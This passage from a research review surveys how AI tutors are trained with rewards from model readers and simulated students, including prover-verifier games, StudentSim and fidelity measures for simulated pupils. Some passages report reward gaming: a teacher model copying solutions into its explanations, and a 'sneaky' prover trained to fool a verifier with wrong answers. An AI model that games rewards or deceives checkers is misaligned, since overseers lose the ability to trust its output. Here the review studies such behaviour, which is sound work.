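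Cetin and colleagues checked the reward before using it for training. They had the untrained teacher write 16 explanations of each problem and ranked each set by reward. They then trained 16 students, one on the top-ranked explanation of every problem, one on the second-ranked, and so on. The students' results followed the ranking closely, with a correlation above 0.89.

Cetin and colleagues also trained a teacher without the second term, and it learned to copy the solution into the explanation. Language models readily repeat text they have just read, so the student assigned the solution a very high probability. But students trained on these explanations scored 34.1%, worse than with no training. This over-optimisation resembles the answer leakage by tutors that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained without a penalty. Cetin and colleagues remedy it differently, computing their penalty from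 the student's probabilities instead of asking a judge whether the teacher gave too much away.

Omitting the minimum and maximum hurt performance less, with students averaging 47.4%. But the explanations grew to nearly twice the length of DeepSeek-R1's, because adding easy steps reduces a hard step's effect on the average.

The proxy problem is milder here than in tutoring humans because the intended learner is also a model. Cetin and colleagues could train a student within hours and measure the outcome they wanted, which was how well it solved new problems without seeing an explanation. The reward was based on a model that reads an explanation, and it only had to carry over to a similar model that trains on thousands of them.

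The second term favours steps that a Qwen model would predict, and Qwen was trained on many textbook subtractions. Qwen would probably predict an exchange of one ten for ten ones, so the reward would not penalise a teacher for leaving that step unexplained, even though it would probably baffle the child who never regroups. The explanations would also suit few children, because the teacher's instructions call for exploration, reassessment and backtracking, and the finished explanations were 39% longer than DeepSeek-R1's.

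### Solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI had earlier used a small model as a checker in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They wanted people to be able to spot errors in the work of models more capable than they are. A large model, the prover, writes step-by-step solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a small one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be right. Both come from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiments the verifier's pretraining used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

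Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then learns two roles through reinforcement learning. In the "helpful" role, it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, it is rewarded for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. The verifier in the next round also trains on the sneaky solutions, so the prover has to find new ways to deceive it.

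The reward depends on how far a solution's score is above or below its batch's average. If four solutions score 3, 2, 0 and −1, the average is 1 and the differences are 2, 1, −1 and −2. In the helpful role, the first solution earns 2 if it is right and −2 if it is wrong, and the second earns 1 or −1. The other two earn −1 whether they are right or wrong. A right solution that the verifier can't follow therefore earns no more than a wrong one with the same score, which pushes the prover towards solutions that are easy to check.

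Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 human contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether all of it was valid, without a calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. When a prover trained only to get right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimised solutions, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). When the prover trained with the verifier, the contractors became more accurate and faster from round to round. By the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the model before training, so the method preserved clarity while the prover improved but didn't increase it.

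But the prover's accuracy rose only about half as much as it did when training for right answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two accuracies at 60% and 80%.

Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by training two models. One learns to solve the problems, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original method. That version wrote its solutions without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee suggest may explain part of the gap. The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems, so a developer who wanted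 to teach from these texts would have to start from verified solutions. Kim and Lee did not test their method with people.

The small model also has to be the right size, so it isn't enough to specify that a model reader be weaker than the writer. When Kirchner and colleagues made the verifier a tenth as large, relative to the prover, as in their main setup, training became unstable. One prover, asked how old a girl's father is, filled its solution with phrases like "let us define some useful concepts" and concluded that he paid 385 dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have helped in both cases.

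### Checking, repeating and solving something new

A person who has read an explanation may be able to check a solution, repeat it, or transfer it. Checking means telling whether the solution is right. Repeating means producing the same steps for the same problem without the explanation at hand. Transferring means solving a new problem of the same kind on her own.

For the child who answered 46 to 63 − 29, the easiest solution to check may be "34, because 34 + 29 = 63". If she can add, she can confirm it in seconds and repeat it the next day. But she would still answer 43 for 72 − 35, because the solution doesn't show her how to regroup. A longer solution that exchanges a ten for ten ones is harder to check but gives her a method she can use on the next problem.

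The studies differ in which of these outcomes they measured in people.

| Study | What the model reader did | What people did | Outcome measured in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| He-Yueya and colleagues | Predicted a pupil's score on a test of new problems | Teachers compared worksheets | None of the three |
| Cetin and colleagues | Assigned a probability to the known solution | Nothing | None of the three |
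| Kirchner and colleagues | Scored whether a solution was right | Contractors judged solutions in 45 seconds | Checking |
| Kim and Lee | Scored whether a solution was right | Nothing | None of the three |

Kirchner and colleagues instructed their prover to help the user learn and to "maximize their understanding of the problem", but they never asked the contractors to solve anything. Their finding is about adults checking solutions under time pressure, who could presumably already do grade-school mathematics.

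Students taught by Cetin and colleagues' copying teacher got worse at new problems. Rewarding repetition is therefore no substitute for rewarding transfer, even when the reader and the learner are nearly the same model.

There is encouraging but limited evidence that when a small model can check a solution, people can too. Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were right. Over successive rounds the verifier became harder to fool, but people did not judge the solutions any more accurately. That comparison comes from a flawed pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have hidden a difference.

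Checking may also fail on harder material. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tests pairs of models in which one reviews the other's answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's small model Haiku rarely accepted wrong first answers unchanged. On HLE, a harder set, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, although a pairing of GPT and Gemini models did better. A test with human reviewers has been proposed but not run.

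A more basic reason for doubt is the expertise reversal effect, which means that the same worksheet can suit one pupil and not another. He-Yueya and colleagues' predictions allow for this by including each pupil's skill ratings, but a student model or a verifier reads the text with only its own abilities. It may also fail for different reasons than a pupil would. A small model might get 63 − 29 wrong because it loses track of the digits, and a slower, more explicit solution would help it. The child keeps track of the digits but applies the wrong rule. She may need to see that adding 29 to her answer of 46 makes 75, not 63, before she has any reason to read about regrouping, and a model without her misconception gives the writer no reward for including that line.

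## Building a simulated student

A tutor can earn a reward for showing the child that 46 + 29 makes 75 only if the simulated student subtracts the way she does and reconsiders when shown the contradiction. A developer can prompt a strong model to play the student, add a profile of the pupil to the prompt, fit a statistical model to pupils' past answers, or fine-tune a language model on real pupils' records. These methods differ mainly in how much data they need and whether the simulated student can respond to a tutor's words.

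### A model that already knows how to subtract

Yuan and colleagues call the basic difficulty the competence paradox. The developer asks a broadly capable model to behave like someone who has only part of its knowledge, but the model can't "unknow" a method it has learned. A model playing the child might write 46 for 63 − 29 and then get 325 − 74 right, because only its instructions discourage it from regrouping. According to *StudentSim*, prompted models can also fail problems that the pupil would solve, such as 68 − 25 for this child.

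Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a simulated student. It should apply a misconception consistently wherever it is relevant. Its mistakes and explanations should follow from what the learner is assumed to know, and stay the same when a problem is reworded. On problems the misconception doesn't affect, it should perform at the learner's assumed level. A simulation of the child should therefore answer 351 for 325 − 74 every time, explain that "7 take away 2 is 5", and still get 68 − 25 right.

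They also want developers to publish a specification of each simulated student. It should state which concepts, strategies, representations and resources the learner can use at a given moment, what causes its systematic errors, and whether and how instruction changes its state. They grade specifications on five levels, which the table applies to the child.

| Level | What the developer specifies | Example |
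|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing | "Play a third-grader who struggles with subtraction" |
| E1 | Fixed knowledge, gaps or error templates | She can't regroup, whatever the tutor does |
| E2 | Knowledge that changes with an outside signal | She can regroup once the course reaches unit 4 |
| E3 | Misconceptions that cause the answers | She takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column |
| E4 | States and changes estimated from real learners' records | Her rule, and her chance of dropping it after a given lesson, come from data on real pupils |

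When a simulated student is used to train a tutor, the most important part of the simulation is how the student changes, because the reward is supposed to measure that change. Yuan and colleagues warn that a simulator that masters a difficult concept after one simple hint is a "pedagogical placebo" for the teachers who practise on it. A tutor trained on it with reinforcement learning would pick up the same superficial habits as those teachers, probably faster.

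The proposal is purely theoretical, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not stay within such neat boundaries. An auditor can test a model against a published specification, but publishing one doesn't ensure that the model follows it.

### Prompts, profiles and explicit rules

A plain prompt is the easiest way to build a simulated student. It requires no student data, works in any subject, and produces a student that can reply to anything the tutor writes. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues avoided role-play by using a Llama model that couldn't solve the problems, but it would be hard to find a model that fails at exactly the problems that need regrouping.

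A profile gives the developer more control. The profile of one English learner in *StudentSim* lists 37 spelling errors, 30 wrong word choices and 17 article errors, with examples of corrections. The developer can write many profiles to simulate a varied class. However, a language model has no built-in way to convert "17 article errors" into the right number of mistakes in the next essay.

*StudentSim*, a paper from Microsoft and the University of Illinois, illustrates this with a chess position in which three real players chose three different moves. Given a profile of each player's recent record, GPT-5.4 predicted the wrong move for all three. The paper also cites work by Martynova and colleagues in which instructors found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat, too sophisticated in their language and inconsistent from turn to turn.

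Yuan and colleagues recommend pairing the language model with an explicit record of the learner's state and a rule for updating it. This is easy to build for subtraction, because a short program can compute the child's wrong answer from her faulty subtraction rule, and the language model then only has to put "46" into a child's words. If the simulated student behaves strangely, the developer can check whether the record, the update rule or the wording is at fault.

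The update rule is the hard part. If the program drops the misconception whenever the tutor points out that 46 + 29 is 75, reinforcement learning will favour a tutor that says this to every child, whether or not it helps them. PEARL's simulated student has an explicit record of this kind, so what its tutor learns also depends on the rules that update the record.

### Models fitted to past answers

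Knowledge tracing uses students' real answers to estimate which skills they have learned. The Bayesian version, which Corbett and Anderson published in 1995, describes each skill with four probabilities: that the learner already has the skill, that she acquires it at a given attempt, that she slips despite having it, and that she guesses correctly without it.

Suppose these are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for regrouping. The chance that the child solves 63 − 29 is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. She gets it wrong, so the probability that she had the skill falls to

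(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.08

The chance that she learned from the attempt raises this to 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.1 ≈ 0.17, and her predicted chance of solving 72 − 35 is 0.32. The calculation is the same whether a tutor spends the next ten minutes explaining tens and ones or says nothing, so a reward based on it can't favor a good explanation.

Scarlatos and colleagues' LLMKT uses the dialogue to predict only whether the student's next reply will be correct. Other models described in *StudentSim* predict which wrong option a student will choose, or the exact program a student will write.

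Chess has unusually good behaviour models because websites record millions of games. Maia2 predicts a human player's next move from the board and the player's rating. It reproduces human moves better than a prompted language model does, but it can't take advice as input, and it predicts the same move for any two players with the same rating in the same position.

### Pooled training, then one student at a time

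Fine-tuning a language model on student records can combine its ability to read with a behaviour model's grounding in data. This is hard because most students leave few records. In the database of English essays that the Microsoft researchers used, the median learner had written three.

*StudentSim* trains its simulators in two stages. The first trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on many students' records to produce one pooled simulator per subject. It uses 100,000 records from 100 players in chess, 7,800 from 200 learners in English writing, and 23,400 from 200 students in mathematics. The second stage continues training on a single student's records to produce a separate simulator for that student. This stage covers 60 students: 30 chess players with 1,000 records each, 15 English learners with 73 each, and 15 mathematics students with 153 each. For a new student with no records,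 the developer would use the pooled simulator.

About four fifths of the training records pair a problem with the student's actual answer. The rest contain a problem, the student's wrong answer, a tutor's guidance and the correct answer. The guidance ranges from stating the correction to asking leading questions. Real teachers supplied the corrections for the English records, but the chess and mathematics databases contained no tutoring, so language models wrote the guidance for those subjects. A chess engine or an audited answer key determined the correct answer beforehand.

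To test the value of pooling, the researchers replaced the 100 players' records with one player's 1,000 records repeated 100 times. The share of moves predicted correctly, averaged over three players, fell from 51% to 46%. The test doesn't show how much the second stage adds, because both versions included it. For a mathematics student, that stage is only three updates to the model's weights. It takes about 20 GPU-hours for all 60 students, compared with 150 for the pooled stage.

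The individual students aren't typical either. The 15 English learners had each written about 92 essays, because the researchers chose the most active ones. The method may work less well for a pupil with only a few records.

### Fidelity and responsiveness

*StudentSim* scores each simulator on later records that were left out of its training data. Behavioural fidelity measures how closely the simulator's answers match the student's, and the calculation depends on the subject.

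In chess, fidelity is the share of positions in which the simulator chooses the move the player made. In mathematics, it is the share of problems on which the simulator picks the student's actual answer from four options. The other three are answers other students often gave.

In English, the simulator writes an essay on the same task as the learner, and a grammar checker counts the errors per 100 words in both. The similarity of two error rates a and b is

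d = 1 − |a − b| / max(a, b)

If the learner makes 8 errors per 100 words and the simulator makes 6, d is 0.75. Half the fidelity score is the similarity of the total error rates, and the other half is the average similarity over seven types of error.

Guidance responsiveness is the share of cases in which the simulator gives the correct answer after reading the student's wrong answer and the tutor's guidance. The correct answer is the engine's best move in chess, the teacher's exact correction in English, and the right option in mathematics.

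In the table, the baseline is Maia2 for chess and the untrained Qwen3 model for the other subjects.

| Subject | Measure | Baseline | Prompted GPT-5.4 | StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Fidelity | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Chess | Responsiveness | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | Fidelity | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| English writing | Responsiveness | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | Fidelity | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
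| Mathematics | Responsiveness | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

StudentSim has the highest score in every row, but the fidelity scores are less impressive than they look. In chess, StudentSim's prompt included five likely moves from Maia2. The researchers reasonably left these out of GPT-5.4's prompt so that its score would measure only its own ability to predict the player's moves. But this makes Maia2's 0.45 a better comparison for StudentSim's 0.51 than GPT-5.4's 0.23.

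Students answered 70.6% of the mathematics test problems correctly. A simulator that always chose the correct answer would therefore score about 0.71, higher than both GPT-5.4 and StudentSim, even though it would never make a mistake. The overall score is a poor measure of whether a simulator reproduces a student's errors, and a separate score for the problems that students got wrong would be more informative.

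The responsiveness scores depend heavily on the kind of guidance. In chess, StudentSim found the best move in 99.6% of cases when the tutor diagnosed the error and stated the correction, and in 76.5% when the tutor only asked leading questions. GPT-5.4 found it in 96.5% and 51.7% of cases, so StudentSim's lead was larger when it had to infer the correction from the tutor's questions.

On a sample of 315 mathematics records, the same trained simulator scored 0.565 for responsiveness in one run and 0.952 in another. The researchers attribute the difference to tiny rounding differences that flip close decisions, and they report stable scores on the full set of 879 records. But independent flips would largely cancel out over 315 records, so a change this large suggests that something else also differed between the runs.

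### Arriving at the correct answer

The chess players never received guidance, so responsiveness can't measure how closely the simulator's second move matches what a real player would do. A perfect score would describe a student who corrects every mistake as soon as a tutor comments on it, which few real students do.

The training records have the same bias. Every record with guidance ends in the correct answer, so the records include no student who reads an explanation and stays confused. A chess simulator trained without guided records had a responsiveness of 0.17, which rose to 0.83 when they made up 2.5% of the training mix. The simulator may have learned to use advice, or it may have partly learned that a correct answer follows whenever a tutor speaks. Its lower score after leading questions shows that the tutor's wording matters to some extent. The Selective Flip Score addresses this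 problem by comparing corrections after relevant and irrelevant feedback.

The researchers defend their measure by citing dynamic assessment, an educational method that tests what a learner can do with help and scores the result against a fixed standard. They also argue that matching each student's actual next answer would mix responsiveness with fidelity, and that collecting such answers for every kind of guidance would cost too much. The cost is a real obstacle, but a tutor's reward should depend on which explanations fail with which students, and a simulator can't learn this from records in which every explanation works. By Yuan and colleagues' standard, StudentSim learns a student's starting state from data, as level E4 requires, but it doesn't learn how real students change.

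### A chess tutor trained on StudentSim

The researchers then used the simulator to train a tutor, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reads both text and an image of the board. In each training episode, the tutor writes guidance on a real player's wrong move, and the simulated student answers with a new one. A chess engine, Stockfish, values both moves, and the improvement determines the reward:

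move reward = tanh(improvement / 500)

The improvement is in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers cap it at 1,500 in either direction. The tanh function levels off towards 1, so one enormous improvement doesn't outweigh all the others. An improvement of 400 gives about 0.66.

Two tutors started from the same model and trained for 20 steps with GRPO, which compared four pieces of guidance for each position. One trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student, and the other with StudentSim. A third tutor was the starting model itself, with no reinforcement learning. The StudentSim tutor trained with the pooled simulator instead of the individual ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether simulating particular students improves a tutor.

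The StudentSim reward also had two extra parts, which the researchers call reward heads. These are simple classifiers that read the simulator's internal activity while it processes the tutor's text. One estimates the probability p that the guidance is Socratic, meaning that it teaches through questions. The other estimates the probabilities of six kinds of factual error about the board, such as naming the wrong square, which a weighted average combines into e. The full reward is

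move reward × exp(−2(1 − p)) × exp(−3e)

If a piece of guidance has a move reward of 0.66, p = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the total is 0.66 × 0.82 × 0.74 ≈ 0.40. If the guidance improves the move equally but states the correction directly, so that p = 0.1, the total is 0.08. When the student's move gets worse, the move reward is negative. Because the terms are multiplied, a factual error about the board then oddly makes the penalty smaller.

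Eight competitive chess players rated guidance from the three tutors without knowing which tutor had written it. They produced 74 annotations covering 30 positions, and they rated all three tutors in each annotation. Accuracy is the share of responses without a seriously misleading factual error. The other two ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Rating | No reinforcement learning | GPT-5.4 reward | StudentSim reward |
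|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.7% | 71.6% | 90.5% |
| Guidance quality | 2.99 | 3.08 | 3.31 |
| Personalisation | 2.80 | 2.42 | 3.93 |

The starting tutor gave 56 accurate responses out of 74, the tutor trained with the GPT-5.4 reward gave 53, and the tutor trained with StudentSim gave 67. The drop of three with GPT-5.4 is too small to conclude that training made the tutor worse. The gain of 11 with StudentSim is more convincing. The three strongest players, who made 30 annotations between them, also rated the StudentSim tutor highest on accuracy, at 93.3%, compared with 70.0% for the starting tutor and 56.7% for the GPT-5.4 version.

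### What improved the chess tutor

*StudentSim* presents these ratings as evidence that a faithful, responsive simulated student is a useful source of rewards. But the reward heads could have produced much of the improvement. One head penalised factual errors about the board, and the raters' accuracy score counted misleading factual errors. The other rewarded Socratic guidance, a style the researchers chose to match the rating task, in which raters judged personalisation for a student who prefers Socratic teaching.

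Guidance quality had no head of its own, and the StudentSim tutor's lead was smallest on this measure, at 0.32 points over the starting tutor and 0.23 over the GPT-5.4 version. Even that lead may come partly from the heads, since chess players will probably rate advice lower if it names the wrong square. Separating the effect of the heads from that of StudentSim's moves would require a tutor trained on StudentSim's moves alone, or one trained on GPT-5.4's moves with similar heads, but the researchers report neither.

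They reply that only an open, trained simulator allows such heads. The heads use the model's internal activity, which a developer can't access in a closed model like GPT-5.4. They therefore count the heads as one of the benefits of training a simulator.

That is a good practical reason to use an open model, but the heads don't have to be part of the simulated student. The style head learned from the labels of a simple word-frequency classifier, and the researchers could have applied that classifier directly to the tutor trained with GPT-5.4. A rule-based chess program and GPT-5.4 labeled the board errors. A separate open model could have learned from those labels and checked the tutor's text while GPT-5.4 played the student. The experiment supports the combined reward, but it doesn't show that the result came from a more realistic student.

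The study also can't show whether the advice improves anyone's chess, because raters judged it but no learner received it. The researchers leave learning outcomes to a future study with real students.

### Simulated students from tutoring transcripts

A developer with records of real lessons can take the tutor's side of the conversation from them. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) used transcripts from Polygence, a company run by Perczel and Chow that pairs high-school students with expert tutors for projects lasting several months. Its archive holds more than 100,000 hours of one-to-one tutoring.

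Perczel and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on the students' side of a large sample of these conversations. Each project had its own identifier in the prompt, so the model could associate it with one student's way of talking. To recreate a student, they reused the project's identifier and added a list of facts that the student had mentioned. Real records seemed necessary because they found that even testers who knew the subject, including the researchers themselves, were unconvincing when playing students.

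Perczel and colleagues compared the simulated students with people who had used an earlier GPT-4 tutor from the same company. Those people wrote 25.5 words per turn on average and contributed 10.5% of the words in the conversation. A model that was only prompted to play the student wrote 66.1 words per turn, contributed 22.2% of the words, and asked about four times as many questions per turn as the people did. Fine-tuning moved all three measures closer to the human figures. However, the researchers chose which version of the model to use partly because it matched these figures, so the agreement isn't an independent test.

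Ten simulated students each had about ten conversations with each tutor, to evaluate the tutors and not to provide a training reward. Most commercial models wrote 150 to 300 words per turn in these conversations, while Polygence's human tutors averaged 72. Simulated students that talk like real ones are useful for finding problems like these overlong replies.

They would be less suitable for rewarding a tutor that teaches subtraction. Polygence's students choose ambitious projects and work with tutors who have or are pursuing advanced degrees, so they may have little in common with a struggling eight-year-old. Before training, another model also corrected the grammar in the transcripts and removed interjections such as "yeah" and "uh-huh", which made the students' speech tidier than it really was. The comparison covers only the style of conversation, so a simulated child could match all three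 figures and still never make a regrouping mistake. To detect that, its answers could be compared with real students' mistakes in records like the 2,000 tutoring dialogues in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*.

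## Checking whether the simulated student makes real students' mistakes

To check a simulated student against real mistakes, a developer takes the transcript of a real tutoring session and cuts it off just before one of the student's turns. The simulator reads the shortened transcript and writes the next turn, which the developer compares with what the student wrote. The developer then replaces the simulated turn with the real one and moves on to the student's next turn.

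*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* applies this procedure to online chats from the mathematics platform Eedi, in which a trained tutor helps a British middle-school student with a multiple-choice problem. The researchers used 1,147 chats to fine-tune simulators, 382 to choose settings and another 382 to test the simulators.

### Seven measures

In one conversation, a student is looking for the number that gives 1/6 when multiplied by 5/8. The student suggests using the inverse. When the tutor asks what that would be, the student answers "5/8 divided by 1/6?", which is the wrong way round. The researchers score a simulated version of a student turn like this on seven measures, each from 0 to 1.

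| Measure | What the researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Dialogue act | Whether both turns do the same thing: answer a mathematical question, admit confusion, ask for information, acknowledge the tutor or go off topic |
| Correctness | Whether both turns are right or both are wrong, if the tutor asked a mathematical question |
| Errors | Whether the simulated turn contains the same mistake, if the real student was wrong |
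| Knowledge acquisition | How similarly the two turns change a knowledge-tracing model's estimates of the student's skills |
| Semantic similarity | How close the two turns are in meaning, according to a model that converts text into numbers |
| Word overlap | How far the two turns use the same words in the same order |
| Tutor response | How probable the tutor's real next message is after the simulated turn |

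The errors measure uses the language model GPT-5 mini to check whether two mistakes are mathematically equivalent. A student's "I don't know" also counts as an error, so not every counted error is a misconception.

In the fractions problem, the real student mistakenly divided 5/8 by 1/6. GPT-4.1, prompted to play the student, wrote "So, would I divide 1/6 by 5/8?" This is correct, so it doesn't match the student's mistake and scores 0 for both correctness and errors. A fine-tuned Llama model wrote "5/8 divided by 1/6" and scores 1 for both. The text measures can't replace this comparison, because they can give a high score to a reply that lacks the student's mistake. With an example conversation in its prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote "So like, 1/6 divided by 5/8?", which is also correct but had a semantic similarity of 0.90 to the student's turn.

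### How often the simulators made the same mistake

The researchers tested several ways of prompting a model to simulate a student. The plain prompt is nearly the same as the one Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave their simulated student. Other versions added a personality profile or a similar conversation from the training data. GPT-5 mini reasoned before replying and was given a description of the scoring criteria. To see how well prompting could work at best, the researchers also gave GPT-4.1 a summary of what the student did in the same conversation it was simulating, including the student's mistakes.

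They fine-tuned two Llama models on the real students' turns, then trained them further with DPO, preferring replies with a higher average score on the measures. The table gives the percentage of turns that matched the real student's.

| Simulator | Same dialogue act | Same correctness | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain prompt | 50.0 | 59.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1, personality profile | 52.7 | 60.4 | 3.1 |
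| GPT-4.1, example conversation | 50.9 | 59.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 57.6 | 58.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned | 66.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 66.7 | 56.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned, then DPO | 68.4 | 57.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1, summary of the student's behaviour | 51.0 | 67.6 | 18.7 |

These percentages are consistent with a total of about 900 student errors. If so, GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt reproduced about 20 and the reasoning model about 8. Fine-tuning on data from real students helped, but even the best fine-tuned model failed to reproduce more than 90% of the errors.

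DPO raised most of the scores slightly but lowered the one for errors. The researchers suggest that the training signal was too sparse. They generated four candidate replies for each turn, and if none contained the student's mistake, no preference pair could reward it.

Three people with experience of teaching mathematics also judged 190 turns. They found the same error as the real student's in 6.1% of cases for the 8B model with DPO, 4.1% for the plain prompt and 24.5% for the summary. These figures fit 3, 2 and 12 matches out of 49. The ratings support the low scores, but there are too few matches to show that fine-tuning beats a plain prompt on errors, so the evidence for that comes from the larger automatic comparison. The raters found the fine-tuned model's wording much closer to the students', at 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.32 for the plain prompt.

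Length is part of the difference in wording. Real students wrote 4.1 words per turn on average, while GPT-4.1 with an example conversation wrote 10.9. When one tutor asked whether the student was happy to enter an answer, the real student wrote "yes" and GPT-5 mini wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D." The 8B model with DPO wrote too little, at 2.3 words per turn, and rarely asked the tutor anything.

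### The right average with the wrong mistakes

The plain prompt scored higher than the 8B model with DPO on correctness (59.3% against 57.6%), although it reproduced fewer than half as many errors. Real students answer most of the tutor's questions correctly, and prompted models do so even more often, so the two agree on most turns even if the model reproduces none of the students' mistakes. StudentSim's fidelity score for mathematics has the same weakness.

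A developer who compares only average scores learns even less. For example, suppose four pupils work out 63 − 29, 72 − 35 and 68 − 25. The correct answers are 34, 37 and 43. Ada never regroups. Omar regroups in the ones column but forgets to reduce the tens digit by one. Lena and Tom make no mistakes.

| Pupil | Real answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 46, 43, 43 | 33, 36, 43 |
| Omar | 44, 47, 43 | 35, 38, 43 |
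| Lena | 34, 37, 43 | 34, 37, 43 |
| Tom | 34, 37, 43 | 34, 37, 43 |

The real class and the simulated class both get 8 of 12 answers right. Each simulated pupil has the same score as the real one, and each problem is equally hard for both classes. But none of the simulated mistakes match the real ones, because the simulated Ada and Omar regroup correctly and then miscount by one. A tutor trained on this class would be rewarded for telling pupils to check their counting, but not for explaining what happens to the exchanged ten, which is what the real Ada and Omar need.

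It is hard to make a model match even the average student's score. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) found that strong models without special instructions outperformed the average student in every grade, while some weaker models matched the average but may have done so only by coincidence. Instructing a model to perform at a particular grade level changed its score, but no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across subjects and grades.

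Questions that are hard for people should also be hard for the simulator. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 20 language models and over 4,000 questions from a medical licensing examination, Cambridge English reading tests and the American SAT. Trials with real test-takers had already measured how hard each question was.

Li and colleagues treated the models as a class of students and ranked the questions by how many models got them wrong. The rank correlation with human difficulty was 0.39 for SAT mathematics and only 0.13 for medicine. Among the third of medical questions that people found hardest, 70% were solved by more than nine in ten models.

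Telling a model to act as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, while GPT-4.1's score on SAT reading and writing rose from 88.8% to 91.5%. The prompts said little about what a weak student is like, because Li and colleagues wanted to see how the models would interpret the role. Simply asking for a struggling student probably won't make a strong model perform like one, though a prompt that describes particular gaps might work better.

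### How much of a mistake is predictable

A real student's next turn is partly random. The same child might write 46 today and 45 tomorrow because of a distraction, so no simulator could match every error. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* acknowledges that the highest achievable score is below 100% on every measure and that nobody knows how far below. Asking experienced teachers to predict the same turns would at least provide a human benchmark.

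All the simulators except the reasoning model picked the most probable next word at every step, which probably lowered their error scores too. Suppose that 60 of 100 students would answer a question correctly, 25 would turn a fraction upside down and 15 would make some other mistake. A simulator whose probabilities matched these proportions exactly would still give the correct answer every time, because that is the most likely reply, and it would match none of the 40 errors. So a simulator can have a low error score even if it estimates well how common each mistake is. To check that estimate, a developer could draw many replies from the simulator and compare them with many students' answers to the same question.

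However, chance can't be the whole explanation. The summaries contained much information about the students' errors. For example, one summary, for a problem about ordering −5, −8, 7 and −6, includes the fact that the student first chose −5 as the largest number. Even with this help, GPT-4.1 reproduced fewer than one error in five, though a summary doesn't always make clear at which turn a mistake occurred.

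*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (Ikram, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed models a student's complete faulty reasoning with only the final answer missing, and told them to follow the student's logic without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6, a strong model from Anthropic, gave the student's wrong answer 22% of the time and the correct answer 70% of the time. Adding five worked examples to the prompt barely changed these rates. Since the prompt already contained the mistake, the model clearly failed at imitating the student.

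A fine-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached the student's wrong answer 70% of the time and the correct one less than 5% of the time. So a small model with the right training can follow faulty reasoning much better than a strong model with instructions. But the mistakes came from students simulated by GPT-3.5 in the MathDial dataset, and the small model had trained on examples from the same dataset, so its advantage might be smaller with children's mistakes.

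### Training a model to make mistakes

Records of real misconceptions are scarce because experts have to label them. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, therefore developed a method that needs only questions and their correct answers. It works in a loop:

1. A language model invents three wrong answers to a question. For the range of the numbers 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 27, one of them might be 17.
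2. A second model infers a misconception that would explain the wrong answer, such as the belief that the range is the largest number in the list.
3. A third model, the simulated student, reads only the question, the answer options and the misconception, and works out an answer.
4. If the simulated student also arrives at 17, the example gets extra weight in training. The second and third models are then fine-tuned on the collected examples, and the loop starts again.

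Ross and Andreas tested the results on Eedi questions for which teachers had written the wrong options and described the misconception behind many of them. Training made the simulated student up to 9% more accurate at choosing the wrong option that fits a given misconception. Inference of misconceptions from wrong answers improved by 15%. The wrong answers the method generated matched the teachers' options more often, with a 64.6% increase in precision.

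This task is easier than predicting a student's next turn because the simulator is told the misconception and chooses from four options. It still tests the skill a simulated student needs when a developer gives it a particular rule to follow. However, the loop only confirms that a misconception leads to an answer, not that any child holds it. The teachers' options are a reasonable check on this, but they reflect what experts expect from students and don't show how often students choose each one.

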